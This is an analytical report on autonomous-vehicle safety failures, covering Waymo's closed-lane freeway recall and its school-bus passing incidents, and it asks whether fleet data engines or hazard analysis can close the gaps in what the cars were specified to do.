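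The order has no end date. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that before the order can be lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. This requirement is broader than the recall, so better cone detection would not satisfy it if the cars still tried to pass police.

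Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles, Potter reports. The DMV has no power over the first three markets. Waymo continued to offer rides on surface streets, at more than half a million a week, and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had stopped freeway rides across several cities.

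On November 19, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The company had no final remedy at that point. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on one and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

As with the flood, Waymo responded by removing a set of roads from the operating conditions. The freeway restriction is more reliable than the flood restriction because a map shows which roads are freeways but not which roads will flood. It is also much broader, since it keeps cars off freeways that have no closed lanes. A narrower limit that allowed freeways but excluded closed lanes would still require the car to recognize a closed lane.

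### No collisions or injuries

Waymo says the closed-lane events behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, Claims Journal reports. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Nothing in the public record contradicts the statement about collisions. The lack of collisions suggests that the cars kept avoiding obstacles even where they should not have been driving.

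But 11 events are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Suppose that each entry had a 24 percent chance of ending in a collision. The chance of 11 entries without one would be

0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percent. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only risks higher than about one in four per entry. It is weaker still if cars entered the same zone on the same night, because those entries were not independent tests. The true risk may be far lower, but the absence of collisions can't establish that.

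The comparison with human drivers averages over all of Waymo's driving, most of which takes place nowhere near a freeway work zone. The DMV was concerned specifically with these zones, where the cars had repeatedly made mistakes. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be unusually dangerous to road crews.

### Weak recognition or an incomplete list?

The recurrence could mean that Waymo fixed the types of closure it knew about and then encountered new ones, or that the cars still failed to recognize types the June remedy was supposed to cover. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger. Cones marked the closed lanes both in the Bay Area in May and on November 9, and by November any list Waymo had of closure types certainly included coned-off construction lanes.

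The quoted part of the November report attributes the problem to recognition and does not mention ranking hazards wrongly. The June change to the priorities may therefore have worked, although "failing to avoid" is vague enough to include a ranking error. Waymo also told reporters that a car may enter a closed lane "and continue driving" there. The June remedy was supposed to slow cars that might be in a construction zone and get them more remote help, so those protections may have failed too. They depend on the car, or someone watching it, first detecting that something is wrong, so a single recognition error can defeat several items in the table.

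There is also some evidence that the list was incomplete. Waymo defined the June defect as involving freeway construction zones, but the November recall concerns closed freeway lanes, a broader category that can include lanes closed because of a crash or debris. The change suggests that the first category was too narrow, though Waymo may just have chosen a more general description. The traffic break is another type of closure, and the June changes for emergency vehicles applied only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

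Both explanations are probably right, but for different events. If requirements describe broad kinds of places, a closed freeway lane is one kind, whether signs or cones mark it, because the car should stay out either way. On that basis, the November 9 entries were performance failures. The traffic break is more likely to be a specification gap because it needs a different response, staying behind the police in an open lane. Which explanation covers more of the events depends on the eight before November 6. If most involved coned-off construction lanes, Waymo mainly has a recognition problem; if they involved crashes, debris or police vehicles, its list of closures was too short.

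## Why did Waymo cars pass stopped school buses?

In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. All 50 US states forbid this, and Waymo's developers had clearly considered school buses, because many of the cars slowed or stopped for the bus before driving on. These incidents are therefore harder to explain by gaps in the cars' requirements than the incidents involving the towed truck and the flood.

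### Two rules about school buses

Waymo recalled 3,067 systems over the problem in December 2025. It again left the cause field blank, but its description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is more informative than usual. Waymo's cars were meant to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo had also designed them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. The second rule makes sense when, for example, a robotaxi is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out.

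On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and it deployed the release broadly in mid-September. After that, some encounters went as follows:

1. The car stopped, or started to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The new prediction method led the car to judge that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
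3. The rule against blocking priority vehicles called for the car to move.
4. The software gave that rule precedence over staying stopped, and the car drove past the bus.

The rule against blocking was older than the August update, but Waymo wrote that this behavior appeared only with that release. The wrong ranking had therefore probably been in the software for some time without doing harm, because the old prediction method seldom classified a car as being in a school bus's way. In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is something in the scene around the car, but here the buses were behaving as they always had, and an update to another part of the software exposed the flaw.

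### Why testing each feature alone could miss the conflict

An example with invented numbers shows how every part can pass its own test. Let q be the prediction software's estimate of the probability that a bus driver wants to pull away and the car is in the way. The car moves when q is above 0.5, whether or not the bus has its signals on.

| Scene | q, old method | q, new method | Right response | Response with new method |
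|---|---|---|---|---|
| City bus pulling out | 0.7 | 0.9 | Move | Moves |
| City bus waiting at a stop | 0.4 | 0.1 | Stay | Stays |
| School bus loading children | 0.3 | 0.6 | Stay | Drives past |

The failure appears only when all three parts run together in front of a school bus, so testing each part separately would have missed it. Before the update, a test of the school bus rule would have shown the car stopping and staying stopped. A test of the rule against blocking, using city buses, would have shown that rule working. A test of the new prediction method alone would have shown an overall improvement. If loading school buses make up 2 of 1,000 test scenes, the new method can get both wrong and still raise the number of correct predictions from 900 to 930.

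Tests of the complete car can find such a conflict, but only if they include enough of the right scenes. Waymo wrote that the cars drove on in "certain circumstances," so most encounters may have gone well. If the new software failed in 1 of every 100 encounters, the chance that 50 simulated encounters would all go well is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

or 61 percent. Nor can engineers check every combination of features. A car with 50 features has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. But this conflict was not an obscure one, because both rules applied to school buses. Anyone who had listed everything the car should do near a school bus would have found them side by side.

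In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how the behavior got through validation if it was new that fall. He adds that if it was new, the company's earlier safe miles came from different software. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the August release, so those miles are weak evidence of how the release would behave near a school bus.

In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Missy Cummings suspects a deeper shift from separate modules toward end-to-end learning. The recall report neither confirms nor rules out this shift, but it describes a separate feature for priority vehicles, which suggests that at least some of the older structure remained.

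### Is a wrong ranking a specification gap?

Waymo's fix fits the label "unresolved priority." The updated software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This change affects how the software ranks the two actions, not which categories of object it recognizes or how accurately it predicts.

Better prediction would also have prevented many of the incidents, because a bus that is loading children is not trying to leave, so a car stopped for it is not holding it up. By the test of flawless execution, these were partly performance failures. The ranking still seems the more important mistake, because it would have been unsafe even with perfect prediction. Once the last child has boarded, the bus driver may want to pull away while the lights are still flashing, and a car that correctly predicts this should still wait.

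Texas law determines the correct ranking because it requires drivers to remain stopped while a stopped school bus displays its signals. If Waymo's requirements included obeying that law, the incidents were performance failures or coding errors. If the requirements ranked the two rules wrongly or not at all, the wrong ranking was also a specification gap.

Wendy Ju, a Cornell Tech professor who studies how people interact with robots, told The Verge that drivers near school buses must use judgment when the things they are supposed to do conflict. Much of driving requires such judgment, but this conflict required little, because a bus driver who has put out the stop arm wants other traffic to stay where it is.

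Even if the wrong ranking counts as a gap, it gives little support to the usual claim that developers fail to think of a situation. School buses were already on the list of situations, so a longer list would not have helped. At most, the developers did not specify how two of the rules relate. Waymo's later recall over freeway construction zones involved the same kind of error.

### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

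| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19 | Classes begin in Austin, and the school district's count starts |
| August 20 | Waymo releases the new software |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo traces to the defect |
| September 25 | First of 12 citations that Waymo ties to the defect |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
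| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations, and the end of the district's count of 19 |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

On September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

NHTSA's investigation began with a news report about an incident in Atlanta on the same date, which may be the same event. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School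 Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing the street.

The Austin school district counted 19 violations, seven more than the citations Waymo tied to the defect, but both numbers can be right because the counts cover different periods and events. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) says the district's count begins on the first day of classes, about five weeks before the first event that Waymo traces to the defect. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates the videos from the first week of classes, when Waymo had barely begun to release the new software. The district also counted every violation its stop-arm cameras caught, while Waymo counted only citations it attributed to this behavior.

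Some of the 19 therefore probably had another cause. Waymo's engineers found the defect while studying an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses, and the earlier rate was presumably not zero, which also suggests another cause. The fix included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

Neither count measures how often this happened nationwide. Austin had put cameras on its buses' stop arms, but reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car.

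On November 5, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. This was premature at best, since Waymo had only begun installing the updates that day. The district recorded five more violations after the letter, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, but they are weak evidence that the fix failed because some cars still had the old software.

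The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pickup and drop-off hours until it had a better fix. On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused because it considered its fix sufficient. Cummings estimated that the pause would last about 45 minutes each morning and afternoon. It would have temporarily restricted the operational design domain, as Waymo did five months later in response to the flooded road.

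### The remote worker's "No"

On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, an empty Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin for a different reason. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of an undivided street, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

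Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and a fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

The immediate cause in this case was human error, not the ranking error described in the recall. The car stopped, requested help and stayed stopped until a person gave the wrong answer. But it requested help because its software apparently could not interpret a bus with strobing lights and extended stop arms with enough confidence, which suggests a weakness in recognition. Waymo seems to have seen a problem there too. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company was working with the district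 to collect data on different lighting patterns.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No." A flashing light is off for part of each cycle, so a brief or choppy video might not show it lit, but a stop arm stays extended while the lights flash. The prompt also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have answered either.

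The procedure itself may have had a specification gap, because a single "No" was enough to release the car. A mistaken "No" can send a car past children who are crossing, which is worse than the short wait caused by a mistaken "Yes". A stricter rule could require two agents to answer "No" before the car moves. If each agent wrongly answers "No" once in 200 times, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 40,000 times. The improvement would be smaller in practice, since both agents would be looking at the same video.

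Almost six weeks before this incident, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria its software and remote workers use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. Those criteria would show whether Waymo intended one remote worker's answer to be enough for a car to pass.

### Incidents after the remedy

Austin's count had reached 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in almost nine weeks, or about 0.6 a week, down from 1.5 a week earlier in the fall. The remedy may have removed one of several causes, but schools were closed for part of that period and the numbers are small.

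The district had also helped Waymo test its cars. An article filed with the Oregon Legislature describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and quotes an official who said there were "another two or three violations" afterward. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation.

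Waymo believes the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough estimate is that they were perhaps ten times worse. A fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, a figure NHTSA requested in its December letter. Human drivers are a low standard here, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 were not Waymo's.

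On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports the agency's finding that most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. If the total includes Austin's original 19 incidents, which all came before that date, at least 20 must have come later, far more than Austin's published counts show.

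The remedy may still have helped. Waymo's cars used the faulty software widely for only about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year, so a lower rate of incidents could still produce a higher total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is consistent with improvement, but schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened on September 22.

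The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause. Koopman expected the agency's final report 12 to 24 months after its investigation began in January 2026. NHTSA's recall query is also meant to determine what caused the later incidents, but opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. If most of the later incidents involved unrecognized signals or wrong answers from remote workers, Waymo corrected the ranking but left other failures in place. If cars were still driving on to get out of a bus's way, the remedy failed at its stated purpose.

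## Does fixing software after incidents supply the missing requirements?

Companies responded to nearly all of these incidents by changing their software. Tesla and Waymo also change theirs continuously, on a much larger scale, through a fleet data engine, a cycle of finding failures in the fleet's driving data, collecting similar cases, retraining, testing and redeploying. This cycle is the industry's main way of handling situations that nobody specified. How well it works depends mostly on how many such situations there are and how much each fix covers.

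### From one failure to a new release

*Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, a transcript, records an early account by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's neural network team. One of his examples is a car with a bicycle on its rear rack. The detector reported two objects, a car and a bicycle. Both were really there, but the planning software then had to allow for a bicycle that might ride off on its own. The cycle for fixing such a mistake has six steps:

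1. Software in the car uploads images when something may be wrong, for example when the network is uncertain or the driver takes over.
2. Engineers add the failure to a set of test cases for later versions.
3. They search the fleet for similar scenes, here other bicycles on racks.
4. People label each one correctly, as a single car.
5. The team retrains the network on the larger dataset and checks it against the stored cases.
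6. Tesla sends out the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Some training data can be labeled without people. To predict when a car will cut in, Tesla collected clips of cars cutting in, and software labeled the earlier frames with what happened next. The company then ran the new network in "shadow mode", in which features run in the background without operating the controls, according to a Tesla letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International. Tesla used the network's wrong predictions as new training data and let the network influence the driving once the errors were acceptable.

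The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that by 2021 Tesla's cars ran 221 hand-written rules for which scenes to upload. Someone has to think of a scene before writing a rule for it. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Tesla's current head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), also describes constantly comparing the model's predictions with what happened. This can catch events that nobody listed, but only if they contradict the predictions. When a car drives smoothly down a closed, empty freeway lane, everything it encounters may match its software's predictions.

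Tesla also replays old failures. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) gives the example of a car that got too close to a person walking a dog at night, so the driver intervened. Engineers reran the scene with newer software, and the car gave the pedestrian more room.

Because its driverless cars have no drivers to intervene, Waymo uses "critic" software to flag poor driving in the fleet's logs and generate better alternatives as training data. Waymo tests the retrained software in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced published criteria for that review. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds automatic labeling and reports from riders and communities to the process. Those outside reports matter because the critic derives from the same model as the driving software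 and may fail to recognize the same situations. For example, if the critic cannot recognize a closed lane, it will not flag a car for entering one.

### What a stored test case leaves out

A failure saved as a test works as a requirement written after the fact, because engineers can hold back a release that repeats it. It is much easier to check than a general requirement such as "detect vehicles", but it comes without a statement of which situations it covers or why it exists.

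The bicycle images show that a bicycle on a rear rack belongs to the car, but not whether the same is true of a bicycle on a trailer or a cyclist holding on to a moving truck. A written requirement might be: "Treat anything fastened to a vehicle as part of it, because it will move with the vehicle until it comes loose." The reason in that requirement settles both cases. The bicycle on the trailer is part of the vehicle because it is fastened, while the cyclist is not because he or she can let go. The reason also alerts engineers to the possibility of cargo falling off, which the images omit. The network may learn the same rule from the images, but engineers can't read it as they could a written requirement, and more images of racks won't show whether it holds in other situations.

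The replay of the dog walker has a similar weakness. The newer software passes at a greater distance, but the case alone doesn't establish how much distance is enough, or what the car should do if another vehicle is coming the other way.

In defense, Elluswamy argues that people often cannot write the rule. He describes a car that can avoid a large puddle only by entering the oncoming lane, which is sensible when the driver can see far ahead and nothing is coming. Programmers would struggle to weigh the puddle against the oncoming lane using penalties that worked everywhere. The argument is persuasive for trade-offs like this, but less so for a stopped school bus, where the law already supplies a rule and a reason.

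### Two fleets with the same starting record

Some simple mathematics shows when learning from failures works. Suppose that situations of type i turn up at random at a rate of λ_i per mile, and that engineers permanently fix each type the first time a car meets it. The chance that type i has not yet appeared after m miles is exp(−λ_i · m). Only types that have not appeared can still surprise the fleet, so the expected rate of first encounters is

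Σ λ_i · exp(−λ_i · m)

*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) used the same expression for defects in ordinary software.

Two hypothetical fleets both begin with one surprise every 10,000 miles. The first faces 1,000 types of situation, each of which occurs once per 10 million miles, and the second faces 100,000 types, each of which occurs once per billion miles.

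| Miles of learning | Miles per surprise, first fleet | Miles per surprise, second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 27,000 | 10,100 |
| 100 million | 220 million | 11,000 |
| 1 billion | Practically no surprises left | 27,000 |

After 10 million miles, engineers have fixed about 632 types for the first fleet and about 995 for the second. The second fleet's engineers have therefore done more work for almost no benefit.

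Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, made the same comparison with rarer events. Each of his two fleets starts with one unsafe surprise per million miles and drives a billion test miles. One fleet faces 100 types of surprise, and each type appears about ten times during testing. The other faces 100,000 types, so testing reveals only 1 percent of them, and fixing those improves the rate to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

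Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail, in which a huge number of situations are each very rare but together make up much of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that simply driving, failing and fixing might therefore never achieve acceptable safety. Elluswamy, who builds these systems, agrees at least that the tail is long, calling it "sooo long, that most people can't grasp it", according to Teslarati.

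A forum essay, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, goes further, claiming that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. The formula doesn't support this if the list of types is finite and stable. After 10 billion miles, the second fleet would have only one surprise per 220 million miles. Tesla says its customers have already driven more than 10 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software. But most of Koopman's rarer types, which each occur once per 100 billion miles, would still be undiscovered after 10 billion miles.

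Bishop and Bloomfield also derived a limit that holds whatever the rates are. After m miles, a type contributes most to the remaining risk if its rate is 1/m, because the fleet has probably already met the more common types and the rarer ones seldom occur. With N types, the rate of surprises therefore cannot exceed

N / (e · m), where e ≈ 2.718.

For a fleet that has driven 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's total, this guarantees an average of at least 540,000 miles per surprise if there are 1,000 types of surprise, but only 5,400 if there are 100,000. Nobody knows which number of types is closer to the truth.

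Driving situations vary widely in how often they occur, as do faults in ordinary software. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) cites operating systems in which the logarithms of the failure rates had standard deviations of about 2.6 to 3.5. At a value of 3, the middle two-thirds of faults differ in rate by a factor of up to 400. With such a mixture, fixes bring fast progress at first, while engineers are removing the common faults, and slower progress later, when a long tail of rare ones remains.

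### When fixes fail, and when they spread

These calculations assume that every fix works. If engineers need d encounters on average before a fix succeeds, Bishop and Bloomfield divide the miles of learning by d. When half of all fixes fail, d is 2, and after 10 million miles the first fleet has one surprise per 16,500 miles instead of one per 27,000.

A fix can also break something else. If an update introduced a fault that appears once every 100,000 miles, that fault would add as much risk as 100 of the first fleet's original types. In the second fleet, it would add about ten times the risk that all 995 fixes had removed. The release that led Waymo cars to drive past school buses added risk in this way, because it affected something the cars encountered regularly.

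Elluswamy calls this the "whack-a-mole" problem. His answer is to train one large network on all the data together and to replay old cases before release. Replay protects only behavior that has a stored test, and tests collected from failures may include few examples of what the car has always done well.

Frequent updates also weaken the evidence that a car is safe, because test miles count only for the software version used to drive them, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains. Statistical models can project a trend across versions, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) tested such forecasts on 51 months of Waymo disengagement data. But reliability does not always improve from one version to the next, so an improving trend can't rule out an unreliable release.

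The list of situation types also changes. A fleet that expands to freeways or a snowy city encounters situations that could not have occurred in its earlier driving.

Two other considerations favor the data engine. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a situation that is new to a car is not necessarily difficult for it. A fix can also cover more than the case that prompted it. If each fix in the second fleet also resolved 99 related types, the 100,000 types would behave like 1,000 families, each appearing once per 10 million miles, and the second fleet would improve as fast as the first.

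The breadth of the fixes therefore matters as much as the number of rare situations, and stating each requirement's scope and reason would help. For example, "Do not drive into fixed objects that could cause damage, whether or not a curb protects them" covers gates as well as utility poles. Waymo's fix for the pole was narrower, and its cars continued to hit barriers.

### Estimating how many surprises remain

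Engineers can estimate the rate of new surprises without knowing how many types exist. The Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If N₁ types have appeared once in m miles, then

rate of new types ≈ N₁ / m

The method works because the expected number of types seen once is Σ λ_i · m · exp(−λ_i · m), which is m times the rate of first encounters given earlier. Statisticians have used related methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

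The estimate would distinguish the two invented fleets if their engineers kept recording encounters with each type after fixing it. Both fleets have about 1,000 encounters in 10 million miles. About 368 types appear exactly once in the first fleet's record and about 990 in the second's, which implies one new type per 27,000 miles for the first and one per 10,100 for the second. Many repeats are a good sign because they suggest that the fleet has already encountered most of the types that exist.

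*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine learning by also counting situations that have appeared too few times, since a model may need more than one example to become reliable. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) works out how large the estimate's error can be.

For driving, the harder problem is deciding which events belong to the same type. If engineers treat lanes closed by cones, police tape and patrol cars as one type, they will record more repeats and conclude that less remains to be found. They also cannot count surprises that nobody detects. Neither Tesla nor Waymo appears to publish counts of surprises by type.

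### What patching has achieved

A software fix can improve every car in a fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. Waymo had new software in every car 32 days after the collisions with the towed pickup, and 13 days after the collision with the pole. Neither kind of collision seems to have been publicly reported again.

For the pickup, this is moderately good evidence that the fix worked. Waymo has driven about 190 million driverless miles since early 2024. If its cars meet a tow at such an angle once per 10 million miles, they should have met about 19 of them. But the true rate is hard to estimate from a single event. If it is once per 100 million miles, there is a 15 percent chance (e^(−1.9)) that the cars have met none.

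Data from the road also include situations analysts would be unlikely to imagine. Karpathy showed a truck carrying a truck that carried another truck, and said he hadn't known that was possible.

Fixes have worked less well where the situation varies more. Waymo's cars entered coned-off freeway lanes again after a remedy meant to prevent it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that retraining may fail, citing the Austin school district's attempt to help Waymo with school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes it harder to find the data that will correct a bad behavior. Using the same driving software across a fleet also spreads its mistakes. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman observes that even if 98 percent of a fleet's cars handle an outage correctly, the other 2 percent can still be a lot of cars.

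Patching is hardest to defend when the first known case of a problem injures someone. Koopman acknowledges that early aviation learned by fixing problems as they appeared, but argues that aviation could never have become as safe as it is by waiting for planes to crash. A data engine can avoid some of this harm by learning from near misses. Waymo found one of the first school bus violations through its own monitoring, and nobody had been hurt. Learning from near misses works less well for rare and severe events, such as the dragging on 5th Street, because a small fleet could easily have its first injury before it recorded a useful near miss.

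### Looking for gaps before an incident

Hazard analysis starts from possible harm and works backward to what the system must do. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from an accident model developed by Nancy Leveson. Analysts list the system's control actions and ask when each would be dangerous if the system took it, failed to take it, mistimed it or ended it too soon. Applied to three of the incidents, it could produce entries like these:

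| Action | When it is dangerous | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Moving after a collision | A person may be under or against the car | Stay still until someone confirms that moving is safe |
| Driving on after stopping for a school bus | The bus still has its signals on | Let no rule about blocking traffic override the stop |
| Driving slowly into water | The water may be too deep | Stop before the water or take another route |

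Each requirement has a scope and a reason. An analyst could have written the first without imagining that another car would throw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. But these rows are easy to fill in after the incidents, so they don't show that an analyst would have found the requirements beforehand.

The method would have helped less with the towed pickup, because the problem was how the software predicted the pickup's path. Hazard analysis seems better than driving data at finding missing responses and conflicting rules, but worse at revealing unusual objects and movements.

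STPA can also produce a very large number of scenarios, few of them edge cases, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026). In their framework, a language model writes scenarios from the requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings. A second model criticizes them, and a simulator runs the revised versions. The framework then varies the scenarios that caused trouble or tries new ones. Hodge and colleagues report that it found more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods. It can combine ordinary things in ways nobody listed, but the written descriptions it starts from may also have gaps.

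Researchers have put much effort into such searches. In *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 studies, 87 of which find or generate difficult cases. They note that leading companies disclose little about their own methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work reaches the cars.

Newer simulators are less open to Koopman's 2018 objection that simulation tests only what someone has thought of. Waymo (2026) describes one that starts from a real event and generates what follows, for example as a Waymo car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. But someone still has to define a bad outcome. If the evaluation has no rule about closed lanes, a car that drives smoothly through one will pass the test.

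UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for developers to write a safety case, a structured set of claims backed by evidence, and to monitor the fleet for anything that contradicts a claim. Koopman's *ICSE keynote* (2022) traces the standard to decades of robotics work at Carnegie Mellon and cites the heavy tail as a reason road testing alone is not enough. *Risk Management Core* (2023) proposes a similar cycle, in which monitors detect unknown unsafe scenarios and analysts include them in the next round of analysis.

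Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes. One car entering a closed lane contradicts that claim, even if nobody is hurt. Under a fleet data engine, engineers might respond by collecting more pictures of cones. Under UL 4600, they also have to ask why they believed the claim, which could reveal that their definition of a closed lane left out police tape or patrol cars. The same driving logs can support both responses. Counting such contradictions also shows whether they are becoming less frequent, but only for claims that somebody thought to write.

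Analysis and training will both miss some situations, so a car also needs a safe way to handle surprises. Koopman regards the industry's reliance on remote assistance as an admission of this. Remote workers can help only if the car requests help in time, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater had detected the danger, so a rule to stop and request help might have worked. The cars that drove between cones into closed lanes may not have detected any reason to request help.

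## Do unspecified situations cause most failures of learned driving systems?

The claim that specification gaps cause most failures of learned driving systems rests on an argument in four steps:

1. In conventional safety-critical software, most serious failures come from flawed requirements.
2. Learned components reproduce what their training data specify.
3. Most of the remaining failures should therefore come from situations and responses that the data and the written requirements omit.
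4. The known incidents fit this prediction.

The older studies of ordinary software support the claim that flawed requirements are a leading cause of failure, but they don't consistently show that these flaws cause most failures.

Bug collections from driving software don't settle whether unspecified situations cause most failures. Seegers and colleagues cite a study that sorted 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, into 13 root causes. Such collections contain only what developers recognized as bugs and omit situations nobody thought of, so bug counts probably understate specification gaps.

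### Errors in ordinary traffic

Learned components reproduce their data only roughly, so they make some errors even in situations that the data cover well. Fu and colleagues ran three driving systems through the same simulated crossroads in clear weather, with every traffic light green. The scenes contained ordinary crossing traffic and, in one case, a car ahead turning left. The systems made 42 errors, including 23 missed objects. Two of the systems, designed for highways and parking, missed 21 of the 23. The third, Baidu's Apollo, was designed for city streets and still made nine errors. In one, it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's route.

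A driving system's requirements would almost certainly cover a cyclist at a crossroads. However, the test probably exaggerates Apollo's errors, because a network trained on real streets may perform worse on simulated ones, and this version used only lidar to detect objects.

A crash on a real street also involved a common object. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit the back half of an articulated bus. The car had detected both halves, but its software tracked only the front one. The developers may have lacked a rule for jointed vehicles, but their data surely included city buses.

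Errors in common situations can cause more failures than gaps in the data and requirements. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fleet has one million encounters with other road users and objects, and that the data and requirements omit 1,000 of them. If the cars mishandle 5 percent of the omitted encounters, 50 failures result. Ordinary encounters would then account for most failures if the cars mishandled more than 50 of the other 999,000, or about 0.005 percent.

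| Ordinary encounters per error | Ordinary failures | Failures from omissions | Share from omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 20,000 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 50 | 83% |

In the first row, an omitted encounter is 500 times as likely to go wrong as an ordinary one, yet ordinary encounters cause most of the failures because they are so much more common. The argument therefore holds only if ordinary errors have become rare enough, which is plausible for a mature robotaxi but much less so for a prototype. Many ordinary errors are also brief, which supports the argument. A car that misses a pedestrian in one image usually detects the pedestrian in the next, whereas a missing rule stays missing for the whole encounter. Companies don't publish the error rate for either kind of encounter.

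The argument also leaves out hardware faults, coding errors and mistakes by the people who support the cars, such as the remote worker's wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

### Counting the incidents

The table below applies the five labels to the incidents the preceding sections examined in detail. The last column lists labels that could also apply, or could replace those in the middle column, depending on facts the companies have not published.

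| Incident | Best-supported labels | Other possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer near Williston, 2016 | Unenforced limit | Missing response |
| Pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | Missing response, unresolved priority, performance failure | Missing situation |
| Trailer in Delray Beach, 2019 | Unenforced limit | None |
| Gates and chains, 2022 to 2024 | Undecided | Missing response, performance failure |
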